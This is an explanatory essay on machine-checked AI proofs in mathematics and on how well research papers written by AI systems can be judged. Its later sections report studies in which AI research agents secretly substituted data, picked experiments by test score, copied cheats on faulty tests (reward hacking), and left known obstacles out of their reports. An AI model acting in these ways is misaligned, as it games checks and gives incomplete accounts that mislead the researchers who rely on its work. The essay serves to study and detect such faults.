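These questions can be quick to answer. In a group with four elements, combining four copies of any element gives the identity, just as four quarter turns return a square to its starting position. About 60 years ago Alexander Grothendieck asked whether something similar holds for group schemes, which are more general objects. In July 2026 a colleague sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample. Buzzard writes in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He needed less than five minutes to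 confirm that its 1,076 lines compiled, that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts, and that it expressed the intended claim.

The fourth question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models turned out to be good at finding bugs in the kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, describes four additional checkers that users can run on the same proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that its checking method cannot accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof, supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner. A fault in the software that runs con-leche could still cause it to accept a bad proof, so Breitner also had AI translate the checker into another programming language. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel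 bug unless somebody asked it to.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The Lean proof of the theorem, which Claude completed in 2026, avoids this mistake. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes the proof's final statement, which requires all three numbers to be positive.

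Buzzard's faulty version could not have fooled anyone for long, because Lean would never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Twin primes are pairs such as 11 and 13, and the twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. Suppose somebody writes that for every *N* there is a number *p* such that, *if* *p* is greater than *N*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. We can always choose *p* = 0, which is never greater than *N*, so the condition fails and the statement is true regardless of any facts about primes. Lean would accept a very short proof of it. The correct version requires that *p* is greater than *N* *and* that *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime.

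An expert would spot that mistake in one line, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a group were defined wrongly, a real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove.

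A Lean file can also prove less than its readers assume. In 1946 Paul Erdős made the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. The first formal version of AI's disproof assumed a deep theorem in number theory without proving it. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a model to produce a version that assumed only the axioms. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

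Even when Lean has checked the right theorem, the accompanying paper may contain mistakes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof, but the user's written proof was still wrong.

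Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the nearest Lean result needs five. They don't claim the paper is wrong, and this is no reason to doubt the main theorem. The difference matters more to people who want to learn from the proof, because they will read the paper, which Lean hasn't checked.

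### From the four-colour theorem to Thurston

Mathematicians have argued about proofs that nobody can check by hand since at least 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that, whenever one of these arrangements appears, a smaller map would also need five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

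In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey this proof, meaning read and check all of it. He argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying partly on a kind of experiment, in which they ran a computer and trusted the outcome. Georges Gonthier resolved part of this worry in 2005 by completing a formal proof of the theorem, which a proof checker verified step by step.

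But Gonthier's proof didn't make the thousand-odd cases any more enlightening. The mathematician William Thurston had argued in "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts about the theorem (quoted in Ng, *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, 2026). He compared it to the experience of people who get a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. Thurston welcomed formal proofs and expected computers to help people write them, but thought the proofs that people could understand mattered most.

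In the 1970s Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began advising students to stay out of the field, though plenty of interesting problems remained. He thought people had left partly because his papers were hard to learn from, so in later work he put more effort into teaching others how he thought. His experience suggests that a rapid supply of correct theorems can drive people away from a subject even when the theorems come from a person rather than a computer.

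### Three results from 2026

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). This map changes areas by the same factor, 1, near every point. Another polynomial map undoes it by sending (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The conjecture was that some polynomial map undoes the original whenever this factor, the Jacobian determinant, is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and an AI model found a counterexample in three dimensions. Anyone can confirm it by calculating the determinant and showing that two different points land in the same place. Terence Tao noted in a blog post that the example was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to have come from brute-force search. He called the post a "digestion" of the counterexample, because people still wanted to know why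 such a map should exist.

The Navier–Stokes proof was much harder to understand. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the equations allow a smoothly flowing fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI took 88 hours to prove that they do, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents exchanged almost five million messages, and the computing cost several million dollars. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. The check was especially useful because people found most of the written proof incomprehensible.

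On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers *s* greater than 1. Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, and it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of ½, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean. By his estimate, a readable version would take more than 250,000 pages.

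The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four of Buzzard's questions favourably, with evidence about as strong as a theorem can have. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two comparison programs had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that statement long before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded the statement to make the proof easier.

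A proof written for people can be much less certain. Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

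The table shows how little the length of a Lean proof has to do with what people can read about it.

| Result | Lines of Lean | Written account |
|---|---|---|
| Grothendieck counterexample | 1,076 | 12 pages, written by AI |
| Unit distance disproof | 1.2 million | A paper written by AI |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13.4 million | A 1995 exposition, written by people |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | A four-page announcement |

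### The Leiden and Fields medallists' declarations

Mathematicians had begun to organise before most of these results appeared. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, describes five values that its working group thinks AI threatens. A proof should give both certainty and an understanding of why the result is true. Particular people should take credit for results and responsibility for mistakes. Anyone should in principle be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. The profession should develop its own understanding and judgement, and choose its own questions.

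The working group asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to search for sources that an AI system did not credit, and to provide formal proofs where they can. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require a human description of the central arguments in an automated proof, and wants them to insist on peer-reviewed publication. It also calls for public computing facilities and regulation of the AI industry.

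The Riemann proof meets some of these standards better than most human proofs. Anyone with a large enough computer can check it, although needing one is a real restriction. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes. But Alpöge's proof came with no readable account of its central arguments.

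In a September declaration that Tao posted on his blog, 25 Fields medallists argued that solutions alone were not enough. In the past, when someone solved a famous problem, other mathematicians studied the new ideas and simplified them over years of talks and discussions, and ideally someone eventually wrote a textbook account for students. A solution was a reliable sign of new insight because famous problems were so hard to solve without it. Now that AI companies aim directly at solutions, a solution has become a less reliable sign of insight, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

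The medallists fear that producing "true/false" statements ever faster could "destroy fertile ground". They argue that ideas from AI will never become fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject. More than 7,200 people had signed within five days.

### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. They think proofs are special because readers can go through the argument themselves and so have a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone's word. They admit that mathematicians often rely on one another's results in practice, and that their proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. Even so, a reader who doubts a step can usually ask about it, and the community finds errors by discussing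 the argument, but nobody can read 17 million lines of Lean in this way.

Tymoczko raised a similar objection to the proof of the four-colour theorem, but the strategy of that proof was easier to understand. It fits in a paragraph, and a reader can see why checking the cases is enough. People are still working out the strategy of the Riemann proof.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "proof". If we reserve it for intelligible arguments, we need another word for what Alpöge released, but we still have excellent reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis. We don't have to take one person's word for it, because the checkers were written by different people and anyone can run them again. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case about what mathematicians want from a proof. A number theorist who can't follow the argument can still cite the theorem, but can't use its method on another problem.

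Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in an essay in Proofs and Prompts. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks that building on machine-generated proofs would simply extend this practice, and that mathematicians could work out together what such proofs mean.

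This is a good reply to anyone who says that mathematicians should use only what they personally understand. But people wrote every part of the classification, and somebody understood each part. When Alpöge released his proof, no person had read the code. Nguyen also compares famous problems to finding longitude, once a great scientific challenge, and remarks that nobody mourns the convenience of GPS. But sailors only wanted to know where they were, so a device that showed their position was all they needed. The medallists deny that mathematicians only want to know whether a theorem is true.

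### Problem-solvers and the rewards they get

Gowers, who declined to sign the medallists' declaration, places mathematicians on a spectrum according to whether their main goal is solving problems or understanding. Those at each end see the other goal as a very important means to their own. He has described this division for about 25 years and thinks the variety has been good for mathematics. He worries that the declaration implies that many mathematicians, himself included, have the wrong temperament.

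Gowers has also lost one of the main motivations for his group's work at Cambridge because of AI. The group was trying to make computers prove theorems by working out how people do it, but language models learned to prove theorems without the group's insights. He is still interested in how people discover proofs, so even someone drawn to solving problems can care about more than the solution.

In the same Proofs and Prompts post, M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medallists about understanding but complains that mathematical institutions have always rewarded output. Departments count papers, and hiring committees compare publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being extremely efficient at producing what it rewards.

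There is plenty of evidence for this complaint. In 1994, Thurston criticised the emphasis on credit for theorems. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy's remark that "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." Bessis, a former research mathematician, considers his best work to be two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal, but he made his name by using one of them to solve a well-known problem. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard rejects the charge that mathematicians started talking about understanding only once AI could prove theorems, arguing that experts have long known that the best prize-winning proofs also bring new understanding. Thurston's essay supports him. But the prizes seldom went to people who brought understanding *without* a new theorem, so mathematicians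 who now call theorems a proxy are also criticising their own profession.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, doubts that the public should care about mathematicians' experience. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in a few weeks with AI but refuse because they value the long process of experiments. If mathematical problems are important, he argues, excluding AI from them needs the same kind of justification as the researchers' refusal, and if they aren't, the public may wonder why it pays for them. This is a strong argument against banning AI but a weaker defence of proofs like Alpöge's, because Juhász's claim that AI proofs give people new techniques to study is about proofs that people can read.

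Doğan also asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain poor at explaining them. If AI learns to explain them too, the missing explanations may be a temporary problem. The evidence so far is mixed. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls most of the papers in OpenAI's October release impenetrable. But some of the best attempts to explain recent machine proofs have relied on AI.

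### What a checked proof provides

A checked proof settles whether a theorem is true, which can be valuable even when the answer surprises nobody. Mathematicians had tested the Riemann hypothesis on 12 trillion zeros, and few thought it was false. They had also spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the hypothesis is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below *x* is off by less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ (8π) for every *x* from 2,657 up. For *x* = 10¹⁰⁰, the estimate is about 4.4 × 10⁹⁷ and the error is below 10⁵¹, so roughly the first 46 digits are right. Alpöge's proof made this result unconditional, and nobody had to understand the proof for that to happen.

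A proof that Lean accepts may explain little, because Lean accepts a tangled proof as readily as an elegant one. A formal proof contains every step, so in principle it contains all the reasons, but a reader still needs to know which of a million steps contain the new idea.

A checked proof doesn't train anyone either. The medallists note that supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills, and Buzzard mentions a doctoral student who began to wonder what the point was after ChatGPT solved a lemma the student was stuck on. But a solved problem can still be good practice. Gowers began his childhood attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem with cubes, a case that Leonhard Euler had proved more than 200 years earlier. He didn't know that, so he learned as much as if the case had been unsolved. Older students usually know when a problem has been solved, and a research career depends on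 new results, so the medallists still have good reason to worry about motivation.

Nor can we tell from the proof alone who deserves credit. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. They combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reached infinite speed, but they still needed a smooth force to drive it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

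The more bitter dispute concerns Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were using AI, including OpenAI's models, on closely related problems. OpenAI admits that rumours of their progress inspired its attempt. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might also have benefited from the pair's work with its models, which OpenAI denies. The 17 hours of formalisation would have produced the same certificate whether or not they had, so an investigator would need dated drafts, messages and records of what the agents had access to.

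### What people have learned from machine proofs

In some cases people seem to have learned very little. Buzzard reports an example from Peter Scholze, one of the medallists, about elliptic curves. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how plentiful the fractional solutions to its equation are. The discoverers of a curve of rank 29 explained geometrically how they had found it. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and Scholze said, "We didn't learn anything really."

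Buzzard reached a similar conclusion about Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents completed it in 11 days, proving 30,300 theorems along the way. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulates the company but writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the work. He was already 99.9% sure that the theorem was true, and the code seemed to follow the early literature faithfully. He is continuing his own formalisation of a more modern proof, partly to write a guide that people can explore.

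Generated code can also be hard to reuse. The company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on how densely spheres can pack in higher dimensions, and the mathematicians already working on the project then tried to tidy up the company's code. Avigad and colleagues report that these mathematicians found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with a lot of help from AI.

Other results have taught people more. Avigad and colleagues report that OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and a result from Anthropic about the zeros of the zeta function both contributed to understanding, and that mathematicians built on them. Anthropic says that Claude wrote up its findings as a paper and that two of the company's mathematicians examined how they related to earlier work. Having a paper to read probably helped, but two successes chosen by seven enthusiasts for formal proof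 are weak evidence for a general claim.

Buzzard found something useful in the enormous Lean version of the unit distance disproof. He calls some of the code horrible, but it contained proofs of hard theorems in class field theory, a branch of number theory that his student had been formalising. A year earlier, he had thought formalising those theorems was a fantasy. A formalisation tool also once caught an error he had missed. He had asked two language models to write an exposition of some theory he needed, and when he gave the text to another company's tool, it produced a counterexample to one of the claims.

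People have only just begun trying to understand the Riemann proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, spent the first two days using three AI systems to write a guide to it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the resulting 265-page draft. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which depends on 13 further hypotheses stated in classical terms. It doesn't fully prove any of the 13.

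On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of 300,000. All six checkers that Rubinstein ran accepted the shorter version. At 500 lines a day, a person would need 93 years to read Alpöge's original and less than two years to read the 300,000-line edition.

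## Can a research paper be judged without seeing how the work was done?

Anyone who doubts a Lean proof can run the checker again, because the file contains everything the proof depends on. But the strength of the evidence in an experimental paper depends partly on what the researchers did before they wrote it, and the paper may leave some of that out.

### One success in twenty

Suppose a company tests 20 herbal teas to see whether any improves sleep, and in fact none does. It counts a tea as a success if a useless tea would do that well less than 5% of the time. Each tea then has a 95% chance of failing its test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 teas fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one useless tea will seem to work.

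Suppose camomile is the tea that appears to work. The company publishes a paper that covers only camomile and accurately describes the volunteers, measurements and statistics. A team that had tested only camomile and got the same data could have written the same paper word for word. That team's result would be modest evidence that camomile helps people sleep, but the company's result is almost no evidence, because the company would probably have had some success to report even if all the teas were useless.

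A reader who knew about the other 19 teas could correct for them, as Pallesen did for the eight tests in the orchestra study. For example, lowering the threshold from 5% to 0.25% would bring the chance of any false success back down to about 5%.

The same thing happens when researchers try many programs on one set of test questions. Twenty programs that guess yes or no at random will each get about half of 1,000 questions right, but the best of the twenty will typically get about 53%. AI makes it easy to try more. If a system tested 100 useless ideas overnight, each independently and at the 5% threshold, it would have a more than 99% chance of at least one false success.

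### Two AI research systems and an invented task

Some AI systems can now take a prompt and, without human help, propose a hypothesis, write and run the code for an experiment, and write a paper about the results. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) looked for four faults in two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

The researchers invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the training data of the systems' language models. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule accepts or rejects each row. For example, it might accept a row only if exactly three symbols are triangles and the fourth is red. The AI system had to develop a program that learned the rule from labelled examples, then report how well the program did on new ones.

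A researcher can make a program look good by testing it on easy data. Luo and colleagues therefore offered the systems 20 datasets, from very easy to extremely hard, under meaningless names, and asked them to choose four. In one version they also gave the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Without these scores, 18.0% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five groups, about as many as random picking would give. That share rose to 47.1% when the scores were included. It isn't clear that the system chose easy datasets to make its program look good, since a high previous score leaves little room for a new record. But someone who read only the paper could easily think the program was better than it was. Agent Laboratory didn't choose by difficulty; in 82.4% of 945 runs, it took the first four datasets on the list, whatever order they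 were in.

To find out whether the systems looked at the test answers, the researchers secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers wrong. A program built without using those answers should have scored at most about 80% or 70%, respectively. Neither system looked at the answers, but both sometimes replaced the data with either a small sample of what they were given or new data of their own. Agent Laboratory did this in two of 20 runs and The AI Scientist v2 in five of 20. The reported score was perfect in three of those five runs. Agent Laboratory gave faster training or prototyping as the reason in its logs but did not mention the substitution in either paper, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out of its papers too.

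The third suspicion was that the systems would report whichever measure of success looked better. Luo and colleagues supplied two new measures, one giving extra weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. A program that is correct on a row with four shapes but wrong on a row with one scores 4/5 on the first measure. They then corrupted the test answers so that one measure would come out lower.

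They found no sign of deliberate cherry-picking, but the choice of measures was arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed that measure first. When the instructions listed the colour measure first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used other measures instead.

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to pursue. Careful researchers compare their methods on validation data set aside for that purpose, and use the test data only once, at the end. Otherwise the winner may just be the method that was luckiest on the test. Both AI systems run several experiments and have an internal scorer pick the best. Luo and colleagues gave the scorers sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They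 then swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The table shows how often the scorers picked each experiment in 200 trials.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, swapped | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
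| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Some of this shift is reasonable, since most researchers would hesitate to report a method that did well in validation and terribly on the test. But they would look for a mistake, whereas The AI Scientist v2 switched about half the time to the experiment that had done worst on everything except the test. The scorers should not have seen the test scores at that stage, and developers could hide them fairly easily.

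### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a reviewer. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half of them flawed, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. They told the reviewer what to look for and gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
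|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Suppose that 30 of every 100 papers a journal receives are flawed, and that the reviewer is equally accurate on sound and flawed papers. At 51% accuracy, it would flag about 15 of the flawed papers and 34 of the sound ones. Only about 31% of the flagged papers would be flawed, barely more than the 30% an editor would get by picking papers at random. At 74% accuracy, it would flag about 22 flawed papers and 18 sound ones, so 55% of the flagged papers would be flawed.

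Both assumptions affect the result. With the logs, the reviewer actually caught 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones, which would lower the share of flagged papers that are flawed from 55% to about 53%. If only ten papers in 100 were flawed, an accuracy of 74% would make that share 24%. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would therefore treat many honest authors unfairly, but could sensibly use the flags to decide which papers a person should examine.

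The gap between 51% and 74% may also be partly due to how the researchers built the test. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For example, they altered code and logs to create projects that had trained on the test data. If they left the paper unchanged, no reader could have found the fault there. A project that had trained on the test data without such tampering would at least tend to have suspiciously high scores. The gap was somewhat smaller for two faults the systems had produced without help, poor choice of datasets and selection by test score. The study also didn't include human reviewers, who might have found more of the faults from the papers.

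A log's value also depends on what it records. Logs of the commands a system ran are better evidence than its written reasoning, which can leave out what determined the answer.

### Borrowed ideas and untried ones

Even a perfect log of an experiment may not show that somebody else had the idea first. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to examine 50 research documents written by language models and search for existing work that resembled them. Earlier studies had instead asked experts how novel such ideas seemed. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased the method of an earlier work step by step or borrowed significantly from one. None of these documents acknowledged the source, and automated plagiarism detectors failed to catch them.

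The instruction to look for copying probably made a large difference. A reader asked whether an idea seems new can only compare it with the papers she remembers. But experts who expect to find copying may see it too readily, so it would be useful to know how many human proposals would fail the same search.

An idea can also be original and still not work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas from either human experts or a language model. Reviewers scored the ideas before anyone had tried them and again after seeing the results. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. It also reports that the AI ideas led on expected effectiveness before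 the experiments, by 6.00 to 4.83, but trailed afterwards, by 4.13 to 4.78, although the later difference could be due to chance.

The reviewers had mostly been guessing whether the ideas would work, and the AI ideas seem to have sounded more likely to succeed. This counts in favour of judging by results, because people could find out by trying the AI ideas that they were weaker than they looked, without knowing how the language model came up with them. The reviewers went wrong because they were judging proposals, an early product that is much easier to write well than to carry out.

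### AI-written papers in peer review

The best-known AI-written paper to get through peer review came from The AI Scientist. With the organisers' permission, its developers submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions, but not which. According to the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, one paper averaged 6.33, in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers would probably have accepted it, but the developers withdrew it as planned. The other two scored below the acceptance threshold.

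*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) notes that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist, said in *Scientific American* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. She has a point, since even if each of the system's three papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, there was a 66% chance that at least one would be accepted. Readers can make this calculation because the developers reported all three attempts, but they could not make it for the tea company.

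The reviewers also read only finished papers. Luo and colleagues later found that The AI Scientist v2 favoured experiments with good test scores, a bias that a reviewer can't detect from the paper. The successful paper may be free of this bias, but its acceptance is little evidence that it is.

Since then, AI systems have contributed to papers at main conferences, with more human help. Luo and colleagues mention a paper by a system called Zochi at ACL 2025, a major conference on language processing. People have to check Zochi's work at three points before the system can continue. The most recent example is a paper on training neural networks that was accepted as a main talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) explains that human researchers used an AI system as a tool, checked the work thoroughly, edited the manuscript and took responsibility for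 it. The paper's acceptance is therefore evidence about the people and the system together.

Reviewers have less and less time to look into any of this. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). One response is to have AI do the reviewing. In *ScientistOne* (2026), an automated reviewer gave 15 papers by The AI Scientist v2 an average of 3.1 out of 4 for clarity but only 1.5 for soundness, and rejected them all. Automated reviewers gave low scores in other studies too. In *MLReplicate* (2026), no research system averaged more than 2 out of 4. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) used three language models as reviewers, and the best research system averaged less than 2.5 out of 5.

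Scores have since risen quickly. In September 2026, Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google presented *ScientistTwo* (2026), whose papers got higher scores from two automated reviewers than the average paper accepted at ICLR 2026 or NeurIPS 2025. The conferences did not review these papers. The team also checked the work behind the papers by rerunning the code to confirm the reported numbers, searching for reward hacking, confirming that all 1,814 references existed and comparing the written methods with the code. It reports that the papers passed all four checks.

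These checks would catch some of the faults that Luo and colleagues found, such as an undisclosed change of data. They would be less useful against selective reporting, because rerunning the code gives the same number whether it came from the first attempt or the best of fifty. The team does report that the system beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems, so readers know how many it failed on. They would also need to know how many methods it tried on each problem and which data it used to choose among them.

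Editors can also question the authors. When a journal was about to reject seven papers, Shah, one of Luo's co-authors, spoke to their authors. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) reports that for three of the papers, the authors could not answer basic questions about their own work.

### Agents that copy a cheat or leave out an obstacle

Reward hacking is closer to cheating than the faults discussed so far, which have mostly looked like carelessness or bad design. Two findings from November 2026 suggest that evaluators could miss serious problems if they see only an agent's final work or test the agent only in isolation.

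Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which correct code failed one of the tests because the test was faulty, as if a test of an adding program required 2 + 2 to be 5. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test, but an agent could also cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions forbade.

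When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could see what their teammates had submitted and whether it had passed. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was labelled "accepted", 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

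Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may take acceptance to mean that cheating is allowed, and that they learn how to cheat from a teammate's code. Both explanations are probably right, since agents copied an accepted cheat much more often than the same cheat labeled "rejected", but often copied the rejected one too. Warnings from honest agents were more effective than rejection. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning and two after a second warning.

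The study covered 17 experiments and more than 20,000 agents, but every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It is therefore too early to say how often cheating spreads among agents that do research. But most of these models would have seemed fairly honest if tested alone, and an investigator could use the shared record to find where the cheating started.

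The other finding is about how agents describe their finished work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's two new models did about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two drugs using records from five hospitals, and one hospital's file won't open. If the agent uses the other four and doesn't mention the fifth, every number in its report may be correct, but the researcher will still think the result holds for five hospitals. She could find the failed attempt in the log, but she has no reason to look.

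### Do human papers hide the same faults?

Researchers were hiding failed analyses long before AI could write a paper. In a 2012 survey by the behavioural scientist Leslie John and colleagues, nearly half of about 2,000 American psychologists admitted to selectively reporting studies that "worked". A defender of AI research can fairly ask why readers should be more suspicious of an AI's paper than of a psychologist's.

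Nobody seems to know whether AI or human papers hide more faults. Luo and colleagues did not give their task to people, and their results can't be compared with the survey's. They counted how often two systems did particular things in an artificial setting, while the survey counted people who had *ever* reported selectively. Si and colleagues compared AI with people, but they measured the quality of ideas, not hidden faults. A fair comparison would require giving human researchers the same invented task and recording everything they tried, though people may behave unusually well when they know they are being recorded.

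If human and AI papers turned out to have these faults at equal rates, that would be a good reason to ask people for their records too, but not to trust AI papers without them, since a common fault damages a finding as much as a rare one.

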